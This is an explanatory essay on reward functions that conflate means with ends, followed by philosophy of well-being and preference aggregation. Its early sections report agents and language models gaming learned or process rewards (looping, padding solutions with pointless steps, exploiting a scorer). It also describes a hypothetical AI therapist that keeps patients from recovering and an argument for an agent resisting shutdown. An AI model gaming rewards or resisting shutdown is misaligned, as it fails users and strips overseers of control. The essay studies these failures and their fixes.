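The third theorem shows that an agent that learns this way in the three-state example gets the worst possible average for almost any M. With a 1% chance of an order, this happens whenever a delivery is worth more than about 1.01. A delivery worth 1 or less wouldn't justify the climb, so the robot fails in nearly every case where delivering is worthwhile.

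Marklund and colleagues expect a learner to recover a mixture of r and V from longer clips, which include more of the rewards themselves. They say severe misalignment follows in that case too, though the theorem about learning covers only single moves.

### When the mistake is serious

Two properties make an environment prone to this failure, according to Marklund and colleagues:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
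- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average.

We can check that both matter by removing them from the robot's situation. Suppose first that a new order is always waiting at the depot, so the robot can deliver every three minutes. The best average rises to 33, and V is 33 on the hill and 67 for a delivery. If the owner used V itself as the reward, the robot would earn 33 a minute by staying on the hill and 33.3 by delivering, so it would still do the right thing and deliver, even though the reward completely conflates means with ends.

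Now suppose orders are rare again but the robot can't stop on the hill. The owner's 5 points then only make each trip more rewarding, and the robot still fills every order. A bonus for capturing the queen in chess is similar. It might lead a program to make some bad captures, but the program couldn't go on capturing the same queen forever. The low reward on the hill also matters. If a minute there were really worth 0.9 instead of −1, the owner would lose less than a tenth of a point for each minute the robot stayed.

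Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about misalignment only for the three-state example. They draw the two properties from that example and leave a general theorem for later work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function will rarely be an exact mixture of r and V. They still expect people's hopes for the future to influence that function heavily, but they don't yet have a way to measure this looser kind of conflation.

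The theorems also assume that the agent finds the best policy under the proxy. A robot that had only tried delivering might never discover that it could get more reward by standing still.

### Agents that got stuck

Researchers have seen agents behave much like the robot on the hill. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others, who trained agents to play Atari video games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. A video from the study shows that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for that only once, but nothing limited how long it could stay on the top rung. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy also attributes the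 stall to conflation, though he credits the experiment to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper.

In *Private Eye*, another game in the 2018 study, a suspect hides behind a window. Instead of jumping up to catch him, the agent moved left and right below the window, which earned it reward from the learned reward function but no points in the game. Sometimes it jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the learned reward function also gave credit for almost catching the suspect, and they treat this as a separate problem.

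The claim that conflation caused these failures is an interpretation. The learned rewards were high in places where people would expect success to follow, but nobody measured V in these games or calculated a β.

People can also make the mistake when they write a reward function by hand. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. Marklund and colleagues recall two well-known cases:

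- In a boat-racing game described by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark in 2016, the designers wanted the agent to finish laps quickly and gave it reward for hitting targets along the way. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, and never finished the lap.
- In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It circled the goal at varying distances and collected reward without arriving.

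If the cyclist had lost as many points for moving away as it gained for moving closer, circling would have earned it nothing.

People who train an agent by praising or scolding it can cause the same problem. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that these trainers often rate how good an action is compared with the best one available. If the agent treats that feedback as immediate reward, it can stay in states that have no real reward.

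### A therapist and an off switch

Marklund and colleagues also describe two purely hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. A common treatment is exposure therapy, in which the patient faces a thought that sets off the compulsion and holds back from acting on it. The patient may hold back for only a minute at first, and for longer later on.

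Suppose a program learns a reward function from experts' choices between transcripts of therapy sessions. The experts may well prefer a transcript in which the patient holds out for a minute, since that is a step towards recovery. But a patient who recovers stops coming, so an AI therapist trained on this reward function can earn no more reward from her. It would earn the most by repeatedly asking for one-minute exercises and never moving on to longer ones.

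This case has both properties that make conflating means with ends dangerous, because the therapist can cure a patient only once but can repeat the short exercise at every session. A company could fix the problem with a special rule, such as withholding reward for an exercise the patient has already mastered. Marklund and colleagues expect that the therapist might then get stuck on some other means, so they prefer a general solution to a series of patches.

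The other case is about shutting down an AI system. A familiar worry is that an agent with almost any goal will resist shutdown as a means, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Marklund and colleagues describe a different route, in which staying on becomes an end. Suppose a person wants an agent to shut itself down, and her choices lead a learner to reward the steps towards shutdown, such as saving the agent's work. The agent can keep earning reward by repeating those steps while it is on, but it gets nothing once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on.

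This argument works only if the agent can repeat the steps or linger partway through them. If saving its work earned a reward only once, the agent would gain nothing more by delaying the last step.

### Paying for progress safely

Designers keep rewarding means despite these dangers because rewards for ends alone can be too rare to learn from. *Tev* (2026), a paper about training AI agents on long tasks, gives an example. If a program that succeeds in 5% of its attempts makes 16 attempts at a task, it has a 44% chance of failing every time. When that happens, a reward for success doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

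The same problem may have arisen in evolution. Marklund and colleagues mention research on simulations in which reward functions evolve. These functions often come to include means because this speeds up learning. Biologists offer a similar explanation for why animals want food and play, though neither is the same as passing on genes.

Rewarding progress can be safe if the reward depends on changes, as in potential-based shaping. Suppose the owner uses V as the potential and ignores discounting. The robot gains 97 points when it reaches the hill and 2 more when it makes the delivery, and it loses 99 when it returns to the depot. The extra points cancel over each round trip. If the robot stops on the hill, V doesn't change, so it still gets −1 for each minute there. By contrast, a proxy that conflates r and V gives the robot a share of the 97 again for every minute it stands there.

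Another option is to use the advantage function as the reward, which preserves the best policies if the function is exact. The robot gets 0 for going on to deliver and −1.97 for staying on the hill, so it delivers.

A learned advantage function is unlikely to be exact. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others, in *Learning optimal advantage from preferences and mistaking it for reward* (2024), got poor results in a set of tasks that end when the learned function only approximated the advantage. One likely reason is that exact scores leave no margin for error. Every action on the best route to the goal scores 0, so an agent that follows it earns 0 in total. If a small error gives some loop of moves a total of 0.01, the agent can earn more by repeating the loop than by finishing.

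### Language models that repeat themselves

Language models trained to solve math problems also receive few rewards, because only the final answer shows whether a solution is right. Many researchers therefore add *process rewards*, which come from a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. Some models trained this way have behaved much like the robot on the hill.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a scoring model on sample solutions. They labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. The scores therefore indicate how promising a solution is from a given step, which makes them closer to V than to r. Gao and colleagues then gave the language model these scores as rewards at every step, on top of a reward for a right answer.

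The language model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. As its solutions grew longer, some steps were only a single word or an emoji. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the problems in the standard MATH test. Training with a reward only for right answers raised this to 30.6%. Adding the step scores to the reward lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it fell further after that.

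This fits the description of conflation, although Gao and colleagues don't call it that. A pointless step usually leaves the right answer as easy to reach as before, so a high score for that step may be a good estimate of V, but it makes a bad reward. The language model can earn the reward for a right answer only once per problem, but it can add as many pointless steps as it has room for.

The scoring model's failure to recognise nonsense was part of the trouble, but Gao and colleagues prevented the collapse just by changing how they turned its scores into rewards. They gave the language model the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that the step rewards added up to the score of the first step however long the solution was. Accuracy was then 30.7%, and adding a cap on high scores raised it to 31.4%, only slightly better than rewarding right answers alone.

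Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw the same pattern with two common kinds of step score. The reward rose quickly, but the answers became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell. They then trained a model to estimate the chance that each step was the first mistake in a solution, and used potential-based shaping to turn this estimate into a reward. A step that can't go wrong earns 0 and a risky step loses points, so padding an answer with safe steps gains nothing. A model trained with this reward, and with no checks on its final answers, scored 77.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for ordinary step scores. On a harder competition test from 2024, it scored 43.3%, compared with 10.0%.

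Step rewards can also speed up learning. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a scoring model trained on human judgements of whether each step was correct. When they added up the scores in the usual way, the language model learned to write the opening thoughts of a solution, which scored well, and to leave out the solving, which often contained errors. Training collapsed at its 25th step. When they instead judged each answer only by its worst step, the model reached the same accuracy as one rewarded for right answers, in about 30% of the training steps.

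This lasted until step 270, when the reward shot up while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to exploit the scorer, which gave high marks to irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and even to empty ones. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best results. The scorer measures whether a step is correct, not how likely the solution is to succeed, so the experiment is less direct evidence about conflation than Gao and colleagues'.

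Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, language models frequently try to "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that earn points, so the training setup it describes subtracts 0.3 points for looping. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes a model that learned to critique other models' answers. Late in training, it kept producing the same critique, and its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

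None of these researchers measured β or set out to test Marklund and colleagues' theorems. The three experiments on mathematics also used small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, and a larger scoring model might score steps more accurately. But even a more accurate scorer would give the agent a reason to repeat harmless steps if it still rewarded each one.

### Robots and long tasks

Real robots also need frequent rewards, so researchers often train a model to judge from camera images how far a task has progressed. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, warn that adding this score to the reward can lead a robot to chase rewards for intermediate steps instead of finishing the task. They used potential-based shaping to avoid this. After a single human demonstration of a new task, their robot's success rate rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or about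 an hour. This shows that a robot can learn quickly with potential-based shaping, but not how often robots chase intermediate rewards without it.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) points out a related weakness in progress scores, which may stay high after a robot makes a wrong move. Its method scores the movement itself by comparing it with what a successful attempt would do next. A robot that stands still loses points, however much progress it has made. The paper reports less reward hacking, meaning fewer cases in which the robot scored well without doing the task.

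A plain progress score doesn't always cause trouble. *DenseReward* (2026) added a progress score to the reward for success in simulated tasks, and the robot did as well as or better than it did with the success reward alone. The researchers kept the total progress reward on a similar scale to the success reward, which limits how much a robot can gain by lingering.

*Tev* limits the gain in another way. Its bonus depends only on how far an attempt has got when it ends, so an agent can't earn more by waiting. An attempt that finishes the task always scores higher than one that doesn't, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent that finishes most often has the highest average score.

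Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and up to another half point for progress on it. One agent finishes 10% of its tasks and gets 80% of the way through the rest, so it averages 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.51. Another finishes 20% but gets only 20% of the way through the rest, so it averages 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38. Training would favour the first agent, even though it finishes half as many tasks.

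## Which preferences measure how well a person's life goes

Many philosophers think that getting what we want makes us better off only if we wanted it for its own sake. For example, an owner may want her robot to climb a hill only so that it can make a delivery. If the robot climbs the hill and stays there, she gets something she wanted but is no better off.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. According to hedonistic theories, a life goes well for the person living it if she is happy. According to desire theories, it goes well if she gets what she wants. According to objective list theories, things such as knowledge and being a good parent are good for her whether or not she wants them. Desire theorists have to decide which of a person's wants count toward her well-being.

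### Means that don't deliver

Suppose the vegetables do nothing for Alice's health and she never finds out. She prefers them overall and eats them every night, so her overall preference is satisfied. But she gets 2 points of enjoyment from them instead of the 5 she would get from ice cream, and her later life is no better for it, so she is 3 points worse off at every dinner.

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives a simpler example. He wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies, a rock band. If the player turns on but he hears no music, he is no better off. Heathwood writes that everyone seems to agree that a desire theory should count only intrinsic desires.

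Counting desires for means would also distort the total when the means work. If a second listener had to find the speakers and plug in an amplifier before hearing the same song, she would satisfy more desires than the first listener, but she wouldn't benefit more from hearing it.

Something a person wants for its own sake can turn out to be bad for her, such as a drink from a polluted river. Heathwood handles such cases by distinguishing two ways something can be good for a person. It is *intrinsically* good for her if a life that contains it is better for her than an otherwise identical life without it. It is good for her *all things considered* if the life she would lead with it is better for her than the life she would lead without it. This is the same distinction as the one between r and Q, applied to what is good for a person instead of what she prefers.

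If quenching her thirst adds 3 points to her well-being and the illness that follows takes away 20, the drink was good in itself but left her 17 points worse off. A desire theorist can therefore say that she should not have drunk from the river, while accepting that she was thirsty.

Heathwood later doubted that only intrinsic desires count. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he imagines a father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card. The son gets straight A's, which seems good for the father. Yet the father may want the grades only as a means, even if he would have to think for a while to say what they are a means to. Someone who counts only intrinsic desires could reply that the father intrinsically wants his son to do well, and learns from the report card that his son has done so.

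Getting something a person wants for its own sake may not make their life go better either. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger does, but Parfit never learns of it. He thinks it is implausible that the recovery made his own life go better. He suggests counting only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the *Success Theory*.

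Heathwood objects that this leaves out too much. A devoted football fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, but a win still seems good for her. In 2006 he proposed counting any intrinsic desire if the person believes it has been satisfied. That includes the fan and excludes the stranger. It also means that a woman who wrongly believes her husband is faithful loses nothing by being deceived, which many people find hard to accept.

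### An addict with a lifetime's supply

Once we know which desires count, we still need a way to use them to judge a whole life. On what Parfit calls a *summative* theory, we add points for each desire a person satisfies and subtract points for each one she doesn't, with more points for stronger desires. On a *global* theory, we count only her preferences about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

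To compare them, Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. She then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant, and neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant or painful. Going without the drug for an hour would become very painful, but that never happens because Parfit gives her a lifetime supply. She spends the rest of each day as she did before. She always regrets becoming an addict and would rather not be one, but these feelings are much weaker than her desire for the drug each morning.

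Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9 and her wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. On a summative theory, she gains 7 points a day, or about 100,000 over 40 years, so Parfit made her life much better. On a global theory, Parfit made her life worse, because only her preference about living as an addict counts, and she was against it beforehand and still is. Most people would refuse the injection, which fits the global theory.

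Counting only intrinsic desires wouldn't fix the summative theory, because she may want the injection for its own sake. Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't work either. As Parfit points out, someone in great pain intensely wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that her pain wasn't bad for her.

A global preference compares complete lives, which already include their consequences, whereas Alice's overall preference for vegetables depends on what she expects to follow from eating them. When she compares two complete lives, nothing further will happen to her after either one ends. There is therefore no V to add as far as her own future is concerned, and her intrinsic and overall preferences are the same. This avoids the problem of means that fail to bring about what she wanted them for, provided she knows what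 both lives would be like.

Parfit's other argument for global theories compares fifty superb years with a very long life that is always just worth living. If the superb years are worth 100 points each, they total 5,000. A life worth 1 point a year exceeds that total after 5,000 years, so a summative theory would then rank it higher. Parfit doesn't believe the longer life would be better for him, and he thinks he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

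### Doubts about the global theory

In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020), Heathwood says it is unclear which preferences are global. Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was about as big as a desire can be, but it wasn't about his whole life. The addict's injection this morning is a part of her life, and she can consider it as a whole. If that makes her desire for it global, the theory no longer excludes the desires it was meant to exclude.

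Heathwood also questions whether the addiction is bad for her. It doesn't harm her health, cost her anything or interfere with her day, so the word "addiction" may prejudice us against it. He compares it to craving a food that a friend introduced her to and that she can always get. He compares her regret to the guilt of someone with a strict religious upbringing who disapproves of innocent pleasures but still enjoys them.

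The comparison with food assumes that the injections are pleasant, which Parfit's description rules out. Heathwood replies that Parfit can't rule this out, because he holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. This reply works against Parfit, but not against someone who thinks that people can want an experience without enjoying it. On her view, the addict still doesn't benefit from the injections, and the summative theory still gives the wrong answer.

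In response to Parfit's other argument, Heathwood asks us to imagine a life twice as long as the fifty superb years, with each year 95% as good. Nearly everyone would choose the longer life. They would also choose a third life twice as long as the second, with each year 95% as good as the second's, and so on. After 90 steps, a year is worth less than a hundredth of what it was worth at the start. But each life seemed better than the one before, so it seems to follow that the last is better than the first. If Parfit still prefers the first, his global preferences are circular, and the global theory has to rank each of the two lives above the other.

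This argument assumes that we can judge every step, but by the end the lives last vastly longer than the universe has existed. It may be reasonable to trust a strong preference for fifty superb years over a drab eternity more than a preference between two lives that nobody can imagine. But anyone who does this has to reject one of the steps, and it is hard to say which.

In a more damaging example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You can divert it, but only onto a track where it will kill you. You decide that their lives matter more than yours and pull the lever. If your preferences about how your life should go settle what is good for you, then dying was in your interest, but it seems better to say that you gave up your own good for theirs.

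### A pill that changes what a person wants

The global theory gives a clear answer about the addict because she never stops wishing she were free of the drug. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a change that leaves no regrets. He supposes that he is married to Sam, is close to his family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will painlessly replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He will get more of what he wants over his lifetime if he takes it.

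Arneson prefers his present life before he takes the pill, but would prefer the new one afterwards. A global theorist has to say which preference counts. Having Arneson consider his life as a whole doesn't help, because he would judge it from a different point of view before and after the pill.

Parfit discusses a smaller version of this problem. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of his choice either way. Being glad he stayed at home doesn't show that he had the better evening, since he would also have been glad he went to the party. He therefore suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be mildly glad at the party and very glad at home, he should stay at home. By the same rule, Arneson should take the pill if it would make him like his new life more than he likes his present one.

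Heathwood accepts this. In a similar example, a billionaire offers him a new city, new friends and a new career, along with a drug that will make him want them. He says the new life would be better for him, but he would refuse it. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because it may be rational to pursue things other than one's own good.

Another possibility is to judge both lives by the preferences the person actually has. Heathwood points out that, strangely, the answer would then depend on whether Arneson takes the pill. If he refuses it, his actual preferences favour the old life, so the new life would have been worse for him, but if he takes it, they favour the new life, so the new life is better. This approach also wrongly implies that someone who has no wish to try a new cuisine, but would love it if she did, would be no better off for trying it.

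*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* recounts an exchange between John Rawls and Brian Barry about the same issue. Rawls complained that people who care only about satisfaction must be ready to abandon any attachment if doing so promises more satisfaction. Barry replied that it is good to satisfy the wants a person actually has, but that there is no need to give her new wants in order to satisfy them. Barry's view would explain why Arneson should refuse the pill. It would also explain what is wrong with the addiction without appealing to global preferences, since the desires the addict satisfies are ones the drug created.

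Barry's reply has a drawback, because some of the best things we do for people give them new desires. A teacher who gets a child to love music gives her a new desire and the means to satisfy it. Music may also satisfy a more general desire to enjoy herself that the child already had, but Arneson presumably has that desire too, and the pill would satisfy it.

*Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* describes a woman called Faith, who can become an astronaut or take a pill and become a pilot. Either way, she will spend a long future wanting to do what she is doing. The paper concludes that she would be equally well off in both careers if well-being is a matter of wanting what we have at the time. The answer may differ on a view Henry Sidgwick considered in the nineteenth century, on which a person's good is what he would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw and vividly imagined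 all the consequences of each choice. If Faith still wanted to be an astronaut after imagining both careers, that would be the better life for her. Sidgwick's test protects our present attachments, but it gives someone with narrow or foolish attachments no reason to want better ones.

### Being drawn to something

Heathwood's own solution to several of these problems is to distinguish two senses of wanting. In the first, which he calls *behavioral* desire, we want whatever we are disposed to try to get, so anyone who acts voluntarily is doing what she most wants. In the second, which he calls *genuine attraction*, we want something only if it attracts us. He thinks only genuine attraction matters to well-being. Fanciullo distinguishes behavioral from genuine preferences in much the same way.

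The philosopher Justin Gosling gives an example of the difference. After a morning's work he longs for a walk, but a note arrives from a deeply depressed friend, and he goes to see the friend "with a sinking heart". He can truthfully say that he didn't want to visit his friend at all, though nobody forced him.

Heathwood applies the distinction to the last slice of a pizza. You and a friend both badly want it, but you say you are full and let her have it. You crave the slice all evening, yet you never wish you had chosen differently. If well-being depends on what you would choose, you did what was best for yourself and sacrificed nothing, but if it depends on attraction, you gave up something good for you. Heathwood thinks letting her have the slice would be in your interest if you felt so fond of her, or so guilty about taking it, that eating it no longer appealed to you. So he doesn't need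 to exclude every desire that concerns other people or moral ideals.

His next example is a smoker who spends a month resisting his cravings. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioral sense, but he would say the month was terrible. If he died at the end of it from an unrelated aneurysm, he would have been better off smoking. The same would be true of Peter, the smoker whose month of withdrawal was worth −6, if he died before the better months that were supposed to make up for it.

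Given this distinction, Parfit's addict doesn't benefit from the injections if she takes the drug without any enthusiasm. If the injections attract her, she benefits from them as she would from a new hobby.

We can also be attracted to a means, as the applicant was to the job interview. On Heathwood's view, getting the interview was good for her even if she is later turned down, though the rejection may well harm her more than the interview helped her. Someone who counts only intrinsic desires would say that she gained only a few pleasant days. The two views rarely disagree by much in such cases, since people tend to enjoy getting what excites them.

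A critic might say that behavioral desires matter too, since a being that has only behavioral desires and wants to win a game of chess seems better off if it wins. Heathwood thinks we agree only because we imagine someone like Mr. Spock from *Star Trek*, who has more feelings than he admits. We should instead imagine something like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which Heathwood thinks gets nothing out of winning or losing. A harder case is a mother who is too depressed to feel enthusiasm about anything but still believes that her son's recovery from an illness matters more than anything else. If he recovers, it is hard to believe that nothing good has happened to her.

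The rats that went on eating without licking their lips seemed to want food without liking it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes this kind of wanting as a pull that makes some things grab our attention, and distinguishes it from the ordinary kind, in which a person believes something would be good to have. The difference matters for Heathwood, who thinks that when something attracts us and we believe we are getting it, we take pleasure in it. The second Pringle exerts a strong pull but gives little pleasure. Heathwood could say that the pull isn't really attraction, or that it has gone by the time we are chewing. Otherwise he would have to accept that satisfying a craving makes us better off even when we don't enjoy satisfying it. Experiments can show that liking and the two kinds of wanting can occur separately, but they don't establish which of them makes a life go well.

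### Preferences as evidence

Hausman, who takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, doesn't think satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. He and the economist Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that preferences are at best evidence of what is good for someone. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes their two conditions for preferences to be such evidence: people must be trying to benefit themselves, and they must be good judges of what is good for them.

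Alice eats useless vegetables for her own benefit, but she is wrong about what they do for her health. When you give away the last slice, you understand what you are choosing but aren't choosing it for your own benefit. An observer who treated either choice as a measure of well-being would be mistaken. Choices are better evidence of well-being when people choose for themselves between familiar things, such as two routes to work they have already tried, than when they choose a pension.

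Fumagalli thinks that some preferences do more than provide evidence. He distinguishes three versions of the theory that satisfying preferences constitutes well-being:

- In the *actual* version, the preferences that count are those people happen to have.
- In the *informed* version, they are the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and they have to be reasonably consistent.
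- In the *ideal* version, they are the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

He rejects the actual version because people's preferences are often mistaken or inconsistent, and he calls the ideal version untenable. Its critics say that someone who knew everything would be so unlike us that we could learn little about our good from her preferences. The informed version requires only a realistic amount of information, which can vary with the person and the choice. Alice would need to know what vegetables do for her health, but not how vitamins work.

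Fumagalli argues partly that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people better off. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, might pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. Hausman could accept all of this and still hold that informed preferences are only good evidence of what is good for people. Fumagalli needs to show that being better off consists in satisfying such preferences, which doesn't follow from the fact that satisfying them tends to make people better off.

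He replies that his theory allows for many good things. Satisfying an informed preference might be good for someone partly because of the satisfaction she feels when she learns that the preference has been met. He admits that philosophers disagree about cases such as Parfit's stranger, but he thinks they disagree because well-being is complicated, and other theories have contested cases too.

More information doesn't remove concern for others or eccentric preferences. You can know everything about the last slice and still let your friend have it. As an example of an eccentric preference, Parfit recalls Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Suppose he knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead and still prefers to count grass. On the informed version, counting grass is best for him. Some desire theorists accept this, while others take it as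 a reason to add something from the objective list.

### Removing the mistakes

Economists who want to use preferences to judge policies often try to correct those preferences first, which they call *preference purification*. For Alice, this would mean correcting her belief about vegetables. She would then rank ice cream first, though her tastes would not have changed.

A person's preferences can be inconsistent even when none of their beliefs are false. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose between a chocolate bar and an apple, which they would receive a week later. Their choices depended on whether the researchers asked them in the early or late afternoon. A worker who wants chocolate when asked late and an apple when asked early may know everything about both snacks, and no fact about either snack would tell us which choice to correct.

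Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that purification makes sense only if each of us contains an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Beck (2022) explains their objection in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* Purifying a worker's preferences would mean removing the shell to find out whether the agent inside wants the chocolate or the apple, but no plausible psychological theory supports the existence of such an agent.

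Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that eating a lot of sugar is bad for it, but sometimes does so anyway and immediately regrets it. Hausman thinks we can tell from her other attitudes that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Infante and his co-authors reply that even this example makes sense only if we assume an inner agent.

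Beck tries to resolve the deadlock by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. If being rational means reaching preferences by a correct process of reasoning, then purified preferences must come from some such process in the mind, and Infante and his co-authors are right to ask where it is. But being rational can also mean having attitudes that fit together, however they were formed. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together. We can ask what these would be without supposing that they already exist in her mind, just as we can correct the addition on a bill without supposing that the waiter knew the right total.

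Beck admits that his account faces challenges too. One is that attitudes can fit together in more than one way. The woman who eats too much sugar could become consistent by giving up cake, or by caring less about her health and regretting nothing. Her regret supports the first option, and Hausman is probably right about her. But the worker with the two snacks may have no regrets either way.

Fumagalli thinks such cases are manageable because people are rarely inconsistent about everything, and experiments show that they are often willing to revise circular choices once they notice them. When a preference does depend on how or when we ask, we can sometimes settle for a range. If a woman would pay £2 for a snack under one description and £3 under another, we can say it is worth between £2 and £3 to her. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel say that one option is clearly better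 for someone only if she never chooses the other when both are available. By that standard, neither snack is clearly better for the worker, so an employer deciding what to put in the canteen would need another way to choose.

### Pleasure and worth in the course of a day

Researchers can ask people how their days went instead of inferring what is good for them from what they choose. The economist F. Thomas Juster used the term *process benefits* for the satisfaction people get from doing something, apart from what it produces. A cook's process benefit is the pleasure of cooking and doesn't include the meal. Process benefits are the closest thing in economics to a direct measure of r.

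*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the *day reconstruction method*, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. The 909 employed women in the sample described an average of 14 episodes each, and a typical episode lasted about an hour. Their reports closely matched established results from studies that ask people about their feelings during the day itself. But the women were a convenience sample, so they may not represent other workers or people in general.

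White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, asked people about their thoughts as well as their feelings, to learn how rewarding they found each activity and how pleasant. "Rewarding" here means roughly "worthwhile", which isn't the same as having a high r. Time with children ranked around the middle of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television, according to First Things' *Does Having Children Make Us Happy* (2009). The Psychologist reports that work ranked highest for reward, with time with children not far behind, while commuting scored low on both measures. White and Dolan suggest that parents who say they enjoy their children may be using "enjoy" to mean both pleasure and reward.

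Whether we add up the pleasure or the reward of each hour makes a large difference. Suppose Omar spends three hours taking his daughter to a swimming lesson, and rates each hour 3 for pleasure and 5 for reward. He would have rated each hour of television 5 for pleasure and 2 for reward. Over the three hours, the lesson gives him less pleasure than television would have (9 points rather than 15) but more reward (15 points rather than 6).

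*National Time Accounting* takes a similar approach to pleasure. The monograph proposes measuring a society's well-being by how people spend their time and how they feel while doing so, which would let governments compare countries or periods without relying on income. But adding up hours has the weaknesses of any summative theory. A birth or a wedding counts for little because it takes up little of a year, and the same hours give the same total whether a life gets better or worse over time.

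Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is closer to a global theory, since they have to consider everything together. A dull Saturday matters less in their answer, but the answer may also leave out most of what their days are like. What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Time use data* (2023) therefore compares life satisfaction with diaries in which people in the UK rated how much they enjoyed each ten-minute period. The researchers used quotas to make the sample representative and collected the diaries in five rounds between May 2020 and September 2021, so the answers also reflect life under lockdown.

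Omar's ratings don't show why he finds the lesson rewarding. He may value being there with his daughter for its own sake, or he may only want her to be able to swim. We could ask whether he would still go if she would learn just as quickly if a neighbour took her. If he would rather stay at home, the 5 he gave for reward is mostly a prediction about her swimming. That rating will turn out too high if she never learns, even though he chose the lesson freely and would rate it the same today.

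## Whose preferences a system should serve

Omar takes his daughter swimming partly for her sake. Her good is part of what he wants overall, so an assistant that served only Omar would also help her, but only as far as he cares about her. A town council that added up what everyone wanted might count her swimming twice, once for her and once for him. So we have to decide both whose preferences a system should take into account and which of those preferences it should count.

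### Counting one gain twice

Suppose the council can fund one of two projects, X or Y. Ann would gain 4 points from X, and Ben would gain 3 from Y. Carol would gain nothing from either, but she is fond of Ben and gives his gain a weight of 0.5, so she prefers Y by 1.5 points.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own gain | 4 | 0 |
| Ben's own gain | 0 | 3 |
| Carol's own gain | 0 | 0 |
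| Sum of own gains | 4 | 3 |
| Carol's concern for Ben | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum of overall preferences | 4 | 4.5 |

If the council adds up what people gain for themselves, X wins by 4 to 3. If it adds up their overall preferences, Ann loses and Y wins by 4.5 to 4, because the total includes Ben's 3 points and another 1.5 for Carol, who is his friend.

Economists call a preference like Carol's *other-regarding*. It can still be intrinsic, since Carol wants Ben to do well for his own sake. So the council couldn't remove the double counting by ignoring everything people want only as a means. If Carol wanted Ben to have a car so that he could give her lifts, the lifts would benefit Carol herself, and the council should count them.

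The problem grows when people care about each other's overall satisfaction. Suppose Dev and Elsa each give a weight of 0.5 to the other's total. If Dev gains 3 points, Elsa is pleased for him, he is pleased that she is pleased, and so on, until his total is 4 and hers is 2. Because these add up to 6, a gain of 3 for Dev would outweigh a gain of 5 for someone with no partner. If their weights approached 1, the sum would grow without limit.

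### Leaving out preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a remedy in 1977. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what a person does or gets, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that equal respect for people requires us to respect their personal preferences but ignore their external ones, because including external preferences would lead to double counting. If the council ignored external preferences, Carol's 1.5 points would disappear and X would win.

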